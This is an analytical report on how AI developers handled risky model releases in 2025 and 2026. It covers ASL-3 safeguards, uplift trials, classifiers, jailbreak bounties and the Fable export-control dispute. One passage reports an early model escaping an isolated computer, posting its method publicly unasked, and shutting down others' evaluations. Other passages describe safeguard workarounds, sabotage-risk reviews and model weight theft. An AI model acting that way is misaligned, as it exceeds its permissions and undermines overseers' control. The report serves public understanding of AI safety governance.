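- Seven outside experts spent several hours each with a version that would not refuse. They thought it could be a substantial help to graduate students, but it also made mistakes that could set back a moderately experienced attacker by months.

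OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that although each new model was only a little better than the last, enough small improvements would eventually push one past it. This seems right, since a company that waited for one dramatic result might never see it. OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5's reasoning model in August.

Google DeepMind uses an early warning level to alert testers when a model is approaching a capability threshold. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached this level for knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the company needed further study to decide whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. An internal council approved the release before that study was complete. The company relied on an internal safety case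 and on measures such as filtering answers, watching for serious misuse and closing abusive accounts.

In February 2026 OpenAI applied the same approach to cyberattacks. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent, was the first model it treated as High in that area. Altman wrote that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* again cites a lack of definitive evidence that it does. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent risky traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety* page. OpenAI also started a trial, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, in which defenders could prove their identity to get fuller use of the model.

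OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users first, and developers who wanted to build it into their own software had to wait, according to The Decoder. The delay could have been a safety measure, but companies also stagger launches for commercial reasons. OpenAI carried over the biology safeguards from the GPT-5 family. It had first activated these protections in July 2025, and they were routine seven months later.

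In all five launches, the company was unsure and chose more protection. But each company judged its safeguards ready by launch day, so these cases give little idea of what would happen if a profitable model were ready before its safeguards.

### The prototype that OpenAI deactivated

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in is the most ambiguous case. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) blamed the break-in on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it described the pre-release model as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

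OpenAI may have cancelled a launch if the first description used "pre-release" in its usual sense, but there was no launch to cancel if the second description was accurate. The second is more specific, and people sometimes call any unreleased model "pre-release". Still, OpenAI had an obvious interest in separating the break-in from its future products, and Fortune (2026) noted that the update addressed concerns raised by the first post's vague wording.

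Under either description, OpenAI acted after an accident, not at the end of a launch review. It also encrypted the model and did not announce deleting it, so it could presumably bring the model back. This is weak evidence that reviews block launches, though it shows that a company can quickly shut down one of its most capable models.

### Are some products easier to block?

Companies may find it easier to refuse a launch when the product would earn little. They may also refuse when no safeguard could block the harmful use without also blocking the main one.

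Voice cloning fits both explanations. A classifier can block questions about biological weapons without most customers ever noticing. Voice cloning is much harder to filter this way, because a criminal and a patient may both want a convincing copy of a particular person's voice. In one of OpenAI's early trials, doctors used a recording from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. The company has to check whose voice is being copied and whether that person agreed, which is harder than checking what the words mean.

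OpenAI's own products help distinguish the two explanations, because the company has been much freer with artificial voices when customers couldn't easily use them to impersonate a real person. In 2023 it sold speech from Voice Engine in the voices of actors it had hired, but it held back the function that let customers copy anyone's voice. Today any customer of its developer service can create a new voice from a written description, but only approved customers can create one from a recording.

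The evidence about money is more mixed. Voice cloning had a market, and investors had put tens of millions of dollars into start-ups such as ElevenLabs by the time Meta offered Audiobox. OpenAI probably gave up some income by waiting to offer it. Anthropic held back an early version of what became its main product. For safety reasons, OpenAI also delayed its open-weight model, which people can run without paying the company, but only by a few weeks.

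The break-in at Hugging Face offers some support for the money explanation. OpenAI switched off the prototype, which had no customers, but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same attack. However, the prototype was also more capable and played the larger part, and Sol was tested without safeguards that protect its public version.

The cases are few and mostly from one company, so any conclusion is tentative. Companies seem to hold back longest when they can't separate the harmful use from the useful one. Even then, they have usually released the function later in some form.

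### What the public record misses

Developers don't have to publish a system card for a model they cancel, and outsiders might never have heard of OpenAI's deactivated prototype if it had not broken into another company's systems. Anthropic described its decision to hold back the first Claude in a couple of sentences of a long essay, about a year after training the model. Even in 2019, OpenAI found it hard to talk to other groups about models like GPT-2, because those conversations would have required candor about unreleased proprietary systems.

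Some cancellations have therefore probably gone unseen, but it is less likely that many were flagship models. Too many employees and business partners would know about a cancelled flagship, and some would talk. Companies also like credit for restraint, as Amodei did with the first Claude. They can much more easily drop a small model or a single feature without outsiders noticing.

Problems that staff fix early are also missing from the count. In June 2024, OpenAI was still red-teaming GPT-4o's speech when it decided to limit the model to preset voices for general release, according to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). A final review would then have had no public voice-cloning function to reject. Staff may have expected reviewers to object to cloning, or they may have thought preset voices made a better product.

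Finally, companies choose how to explain a delay. Safety is a respectable reason for being late, so a company might cite it when the product also has ordinary technical problems. Or it might talk about exciting research rather than a bad test result. OpenAI cited research when it delayed its open-weight model in June 2025 and safety tests when it delayed the model again in July, and outsiders can't check how much each contributed.

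OpenAI gave more than one cause for Astra's delay. A spokesperson said that everything paused after the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in, so some of the weeks of delay came from a company-wide emergency rather than from anything a review found in Astra.

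## What did the ASL-3 decision change for Claude Opus 4?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, with ASL-3 protections, without knowing whether the model needed them. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action" and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model fell below the threshold for requiring them.

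The ASL-3 decision made Claude Opus 4 harder to steal and harder to use to cause one kind of catastrophe. As far as outsiders can tell, it did not delay the launch, and most customers would rarely have noticed the added protections.

### Why doubt was enough

A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and use it. Anthropic compared what these people could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year.

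Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep the weaker ASL-2 protections. Staff had to map the most likely routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills to carry them out. They also had to try to draw those skills out as hard as a realistic attacker would, and forecast how much further training might improve the results. If they could not make this case, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections. Anthropic expected that it might spend long periods unable to show either that a model was close to the threshold or that it was safely below it.

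After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger ASL-3 protections whether or not it had established a need for them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start learning from their use.

Anthropic said it adopted ASL-3 "proactively", under a policy that let it use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But the same policy required ASL-3 once Anthropic could not clear Opus 4 for a lower standard. Anthropic did choose to start preparing early, and that probably mattered more. A company that began building classifiers only after a worrying test result would have had to improvise or hold the model back.

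### The weapons-planning trial

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a trial with human participants. Its red team had argued that quiz scores are not enough, and that testers should measure how much a model helps people compared with the easiest alternative, the internet. Such trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

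In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other participants could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

The control group scored 25% on average, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic assessed in the same system card, scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much. Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

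Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out a need for ASL-3. This was reasonable, because the ratio would have been about 2.9 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. With so few people in each group and such varied scores, chance could easily account for a three-point difference.

The upper line, the ratio that Anthropic associated with significant extra risk, was less useful because the trial could not have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative measure, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two scores. The trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could not show that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Anthropic had adopted these lines to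 be cautious about clearing models, so it may not have expected the trial to prove danger.

### Mixed results elsewhere

The other biology tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% counts towards clearing a model, above 80% counts towards ASL-3 | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
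| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 | Beat experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' screening | A complete, workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory research questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Not reached |

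Opus 4 passed the upper line on one of the two virology tasks, but it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions. Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on 18 of them. The image test could no longer separate the models, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this field.

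Experts disagreed more about how much Opus 4 increased risk than about whether it did. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. But Opus 4 made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers, and every participant in the planning trial had at least one critical failure.

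Anthropic was also unsure how well any written test could predict real attacks. Experts disagree about how much a lack of hands-on laboratory skill holds people back, and a good plan may be of little use to someone who can't carry it out. The company relied on British and American government institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear risks, and ran no tests of its own in these areas.

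Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 even though it scored in the middle band on both virology tasks, where the company's guidelines called for more evaluation. The planning trial and expert interviews supported that decision, although the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Doubt on a single test did not automatically lead to ASL-3, so Anthropic still had to judge how much doubt was acceptable.

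Anthropic could more easily rule out the next level, ASL-4, which covers models that would substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the automated tests for that level, and specialists thought it unlikely to help experts much in designing new weapons.

### New limits on misuse

The main new protection was a set of real-time classifiers. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses into prohibited, clearly acceptable, and acceptable but close to dangerous, then had a model write examples of each. ASL-3 was meant to guard against CBRN weapons in general, but at launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them.

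The company focused on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's protections across a whole subject. It expected an attacker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that worked once would be of limited use.

Several other measures supported the classifiers. Slower, more accurate monitors checked conversations afterwards, and contractors watched forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a good one could earn $520 an hour. Once Anthropic knew about a jailbreak, it could often adjust the classifiers within ten days. Organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking after Anthropic vetted them by hand.

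### New limits on theft

Anyone who stole the model's weights could run the model without classifiers, so Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice at careful companies. For example, an employee who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically.

Anthropic also used a more unusual control, a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weight files are very large, so the limit would make stealing them take longer and give security systems a better chance to notice and block the transfer. The limits were preliminary at launch. Anthropic hoped to tighten them until even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to take the weights unnoticed.

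The standard also called for roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related jobs. Anthropic reported 5.2%, just inside the range.

### What ASL-3 left out

Anthropic did not design the new safeguards to stop someone from getting a single, commonly available fact, such as a chemical formula, or to deal with harms unrelated to CBRN weapons. It accepted weaker protection against attackers who needed only a little help and against routes to a weapon that it had not studied. Version 2.2 had no threshold for cyberattacks, only a promise to keep assessing them. The security standard did not cover the most capable state hackers or employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

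Some of these limits depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own policy, which required protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) takes this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledges that a stricter reading might require protection on every path, or complete protection on the likely ones, but argues that the burden would be disproportionate.

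Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged whether it had complied. Perfect protection is impossible, but safeguards can fall well short of perfection and still provide more than "significant obstacles". A somewhat stricter reading of the standard might have delayed the launch.

### The price of precaution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's research paper on the method, reported that the early classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 conversations.

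For the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic promised that its classifiers would require only "moderate" extra computing and said it had significantly reduced how often they blocked legitimate requests. It used smaller classifiers than those in an earlier public red-teaming challenge and aimed to block fewer legitimate requests with them. Anthropic admitted that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the challenge results implied. Customers' convenience and computing costs had some influence on the safeguard's strength, though outsiders can't tell how much.

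Later classifiers refused far fewer requests and needed far less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refused 0.05% of production traffic. A detector that needs very little compute checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The paper's figures suggest that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run a model.

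The safeguards added moderate computing costs and raised few false alarms, which helps explain why Anthropic could launch Opus 4 without settling whether it was dangerous enough to need them. Protecting the model was less of a burden than answering that question. If the safeguards had blocked one customer in ten, the company would have had a strong commercial reason to find out.

### The promise to define the next level

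On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of breaking its September 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) pointed out that Opus 4 was launching under ASL-3 while the policy still had no full definition of ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise also covered the tests that would warn of a model approaching those thresholds, and that Anthropic was supposed to define these before it trained an ASL-3 model.

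Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had defined the weapons threshold for the next level and tested Opus 4 against it. But it had not yet set out the protections that a model at that level would need, and it described its work on the threats at that level as preliminary. These gaps made little difference to Opus 4, which was well short of the threshold, but they would have mattered if the next model had made a much larger jump in capability.

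Anthropic had dropped the promise openly, though not prominently. In the changelog inside version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, it stated that it would no longer commit to defining the next level's tests in advance, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on Anthropic's policy page included the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

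Opus 4's provisional status complicates the charge a little. Anthropic had not found that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold, so one could argue that it had not yet "reached" ASL-3 as the 2023 policy used the term. This argument is a technicality, but it shows that leaving the question open could also be convenient for Anthropic.

### The security change eight days before launch

Before version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a foreign state and every "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. In a comment below the article, Lovely considered this a more significant retreat than the change to the ASL-4 promise.

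Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and argued that the wider exclusion fitted the threat. Its main worry about biological weapons was that large numbers of people would get unguarded access to a model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. Because relatively few employees could steal the weights, it thought they did not affect the risk much. Its other threshold at this level was AI that can do the work of a junior researcher. There, the company was mostly concerned about models sabotaging its work from inside, which does not require a theft.

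The argument about jailbreaks is plausible, since anyone can copy a prompt from a public forum, but the rest is less convincing. The standard still required strong protection against organised crime. Criminals often break in through an employee's account, so it is hard to keep them out if the standard doesn't cover the employees with the most useful access, although requiring a second person to approve access helps. Thieves might also steal the model for commercial reasons and later leak copies without classifiers. Anthropic did not say how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders, so outsiders couldn't judge how minor the revision was.

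The timing of the change is harder to defend than the reasoning behind it. A company that comfortably met the old standard would have had little need to change it a week before its first ASL-3 launch. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or it may only have wanted the text to match its view of the threat. But if it had fallen short, version 2.2 would be an example of a company changing its rule to avoid reshaping the launch further.

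### A question that outlived the model

Anthropic kept using ASL-3 after Opus 4, releasing Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 under it later in 2025. It released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, so it was evidently still willing to use the lower standard when it thought the evidence allowed it.

Anthropic never announced whether Claude Opus 4 had needed ASL-3. When it rewrote its policy nine months after the launch, a long laboratory trial it had supported had still not given a clear result on biological risk. By then the company had no practical reason to revisit the question, because it had found ASL-3 affordable and was applying the standard to stronger models.

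For safety, this was mostly a good way to handle uncertainty, because Anthropic could apply the protections without first proving that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A rule that required proof would have allowed Opus 4 to be released under ASL-2.

But the same rule meant nobody had to show that the model was safe enough without the protections, or measure how dangerous it was. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that someone could try to make something like COVID with the model's help and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The company could believe this and launch the same day, because the decision now depended on whether the safeguards were good enough. Any reviewer who wanted to stop the launch would have had to challenge the safeguards, which Anthropic had spent months preparing, rather than the model.

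The lack of a finding that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections also weakened Anthropic's case to governments. Being unable to rule out that need is a good enough reason for one company to switch on a classifier, but a much weaker argument for a law.

A similar problem came up in February 2026 with the threshold for AI that can do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was becoming hard to be sure of and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It supplemented that judgment by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Again, uncertainty about a model led to an extra precaution rather than a delay.

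This approach works only while a company has a stronger set of protections to move to. Anthropic had one ready for Opus 4 but had never fully specified the set after that. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic uses the safety levels only to describe protections on existing models. It considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future abilities and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Reviewers who are unsure about a much more dangerous model will therefore have no predefined higher level to assign it to.

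## What happened to the models that were withheld or withdrawn in 2026?

The models in 2026's biggest release disputes all reached customers within about three months, in changed form. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its hacking ability, then released a successor with strong safeguards in June. Three days later, US export controls forced the successor off the market, and it returned on 1 July with an extra classifier. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 for 13 days at the government's request.

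| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic cleared an early Mythos Preview for internal use | Staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Selected partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone (Fable), partners (Mythos) |
| 12 June | The government imposed export controls on both | No customers |
| 26 June | The government let Mythos 5 return in part, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 | Approved US organisations (Mythos), about 20 partners (GPT-5.6) |
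| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Everyone |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly | Everyone |

### A day of testing before staff use

During training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be far more capable than its earlier models. It worried that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it kept a new model out of its staff's coding tools for a 24-hour review. According to the system card, a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including replaying a week of real staff requests, checking whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and trying to get it to steal its own weights. The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and research leaders then cleared the model for staff use.

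The review missed the worst problems. In a later test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, when a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar ones that colleagues were running. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, adjusted the training several times, and found no equally severe misbehaviour in the final model.

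A longer review might have caught more, but Anthropic found that its tests were bad at imitating the long working sessions in which these problems arose. Staff use exposed the problems and further training reduced them, as with OpenAI's long-running research model.

### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and, in many cases, write working attacks on them with little human help. It succeeded on every attempt at the 35 challenges Anthropic took from a public hacking benchmark, so the benchmark was no longer useful. It scored 83% on a test of reproducing known flaws in open-source software, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

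Defenders need these skills to find and patch flaws before criminals do, so Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software and limited them to security work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

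The partners' version had fewer restrictions than an ordinary release, and the main safeguard was the choice of partners. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor for misuse but not to block anything, because defenders may need to write an attack to prove that a flaw is serious.

Anthropic withheld the model but hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It planned to block most dangerous hacking requests in any general release, but gave no date for one.

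### Did the policy fail to govern the decision?

In a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had concluded under the policy that catastrophic risks "remain low". It thought the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even with a general release, though it was quite uncertain about this.

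Critics took the footnote as evidence that the policy no longer controlled releases. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. Two months later it had a model it considered too dangerous to sell, and no rule required it to withhold the model.

In Anthropic's defence, the policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A wave of cyberattacks could do enormous damage without reaching that level. A company can also hold back a model for good reasons unrelated to its policy on catastrophes.

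The February rewrite probably made little difference here, because version 2.2 had no threshold for cyberattacks either. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic uses a much lower bar for catastrophic risk, with the same figures as OpenAI's, of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. A serious cyberattack could easily exceed that bar, and OpenAI already had thresholds for hacking ability. The policy failed in the sense that it left out the danger that mattered most for this model.

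Even in the areas the policy did cover, the finding of low risk depended heavily on judgment. One threshold was AI that fits two years of progress in AI development into one. Anthropic estimated that its models had improved at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate in the period up to Mythos Preview, depending on where it divided the two periods. It attributed the change to human research, but could not publish the details. Its technical staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since research also needs scarce computing power. That is plausible, but the pace would double if it rose with the square root of productivity. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

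A smaller dispute concerned when Anthropic had to report risks. The policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a much more capable model, and within 30 days of internal use if that use posed significant extra risk. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, 42 days after staff got the model and after some outside organisations had tried it. Whether it was late depends on the meaning of "publicly" and "significant", which the policy did not define clearly. The delay probably did little harm, but with terms this unclear, a company can always meet the deadline by deciding afterwards when the reporting period began.

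### Back after 63 days

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers.

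If a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told of the switch. This disrupts customers less than a refusal would, so Anthropic could flag far more requests. It set the classifiers to catch many that were probably harmless. As a result, someone who gets slightly past a classifier is likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

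Most programmers would rarely notice the classifiers, but Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, so many scientists were in effect using that model instead. Anthropic wanted to release Fable safely as early as possible, so it accepted "overly broad safeguards." A company willing to wait could have spent more time training its classifiers to distinguish gene therapists from bioterrorists.

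Much had changed since April. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

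Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. Both could have played a part. The extra staff and testing suggest that Anthropic did more than change its mind, but commercial pressure may help explain why it launched with classifiers it knew were too broad.

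### The executive order and the export controls

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that the order also ruled out any reading that would authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security argued that a compulsory scheme would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress.

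Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing law. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary on 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted officials. On the morning of 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

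That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable or Mythos, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

### Two accounts of the same day

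Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply but disagreed with the decision. It called the weakness narrow and said the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new launches across the industry. But it also supported giving the government power to block unsafe launches, through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

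Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

Officials described a more serious weakness and an uncooperative company. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials said the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said officials had given it no details.

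The government was also worried about China. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had withdrawn this access without any such threat.

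This second worry, that the wrong people might get access, helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had lifted that model's cybersecurity safeguards for its partners, so a way past Fable's safeguards was no new reason to restrict Mythos 5.

Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case on the technical question. It named the models that could do the same things, so other researchers could check at least part of its claim. The government did not publish its order or its analysis. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that no other agency had reviewed it.

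Anthropic's behavior is harder to judge. But both sides agree that the government informally asked the company to take Fable down before the letter arrived, and Fable stayed up until the evening. Anthropic withdrew the model only after the letter legally required it to.

### The terms of Fable's return

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that it was still unclear how the company had dealt with the government's concerns. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

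Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that eight models, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, the new classifier made Fable less useful to programmers and removed little danger.

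Anthropic also wrote that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary of the centre's view is accurate, the classifier was at least partly a concession made to reach a settlement, since the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable had when officials forced it offline. One source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios in mid-June that the solution might simply be a change of attitude.

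The rest of the settlement may matter more. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find. In June the two sides had no such shared standard, and they disagreed most about the first factor.

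### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary request

While Fable was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. According to Quartz (2026), the group had 20 members, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", but that it was the best route to a wider release within weeks.

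The restrictions ended in early July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied having given OpenAI clearance, since "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

The official was right that early access is voluntary under the executive order. But OpenAI received the request while its main rival's best public model was offline on government orders. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's procedure. In August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". That seems a fair description of OpenAI's position in June, even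 though nobody formally ordered the company to do anything.

### Restraint without a rule

After a decision in April, Anthropic withheld its best model for two months from most of the customers who would have paid for it. This was the strongest act of restraint by a developer in 2026. The decision came from the company's leadership rather than its formal policy, under which Anthropic had never withheld a flagship model in this way.

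The decision may have cost less than it appears. Partners could pay to use Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens, more than twice the later price of Fable. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, since it was still rationing Fable for subscribers in June. The policy did not require the restriction, but it indirectly helped make the June launch possible, because Fable's classifiers grew out of earlier ones, including those Anthropic had built to meet ASL-3.

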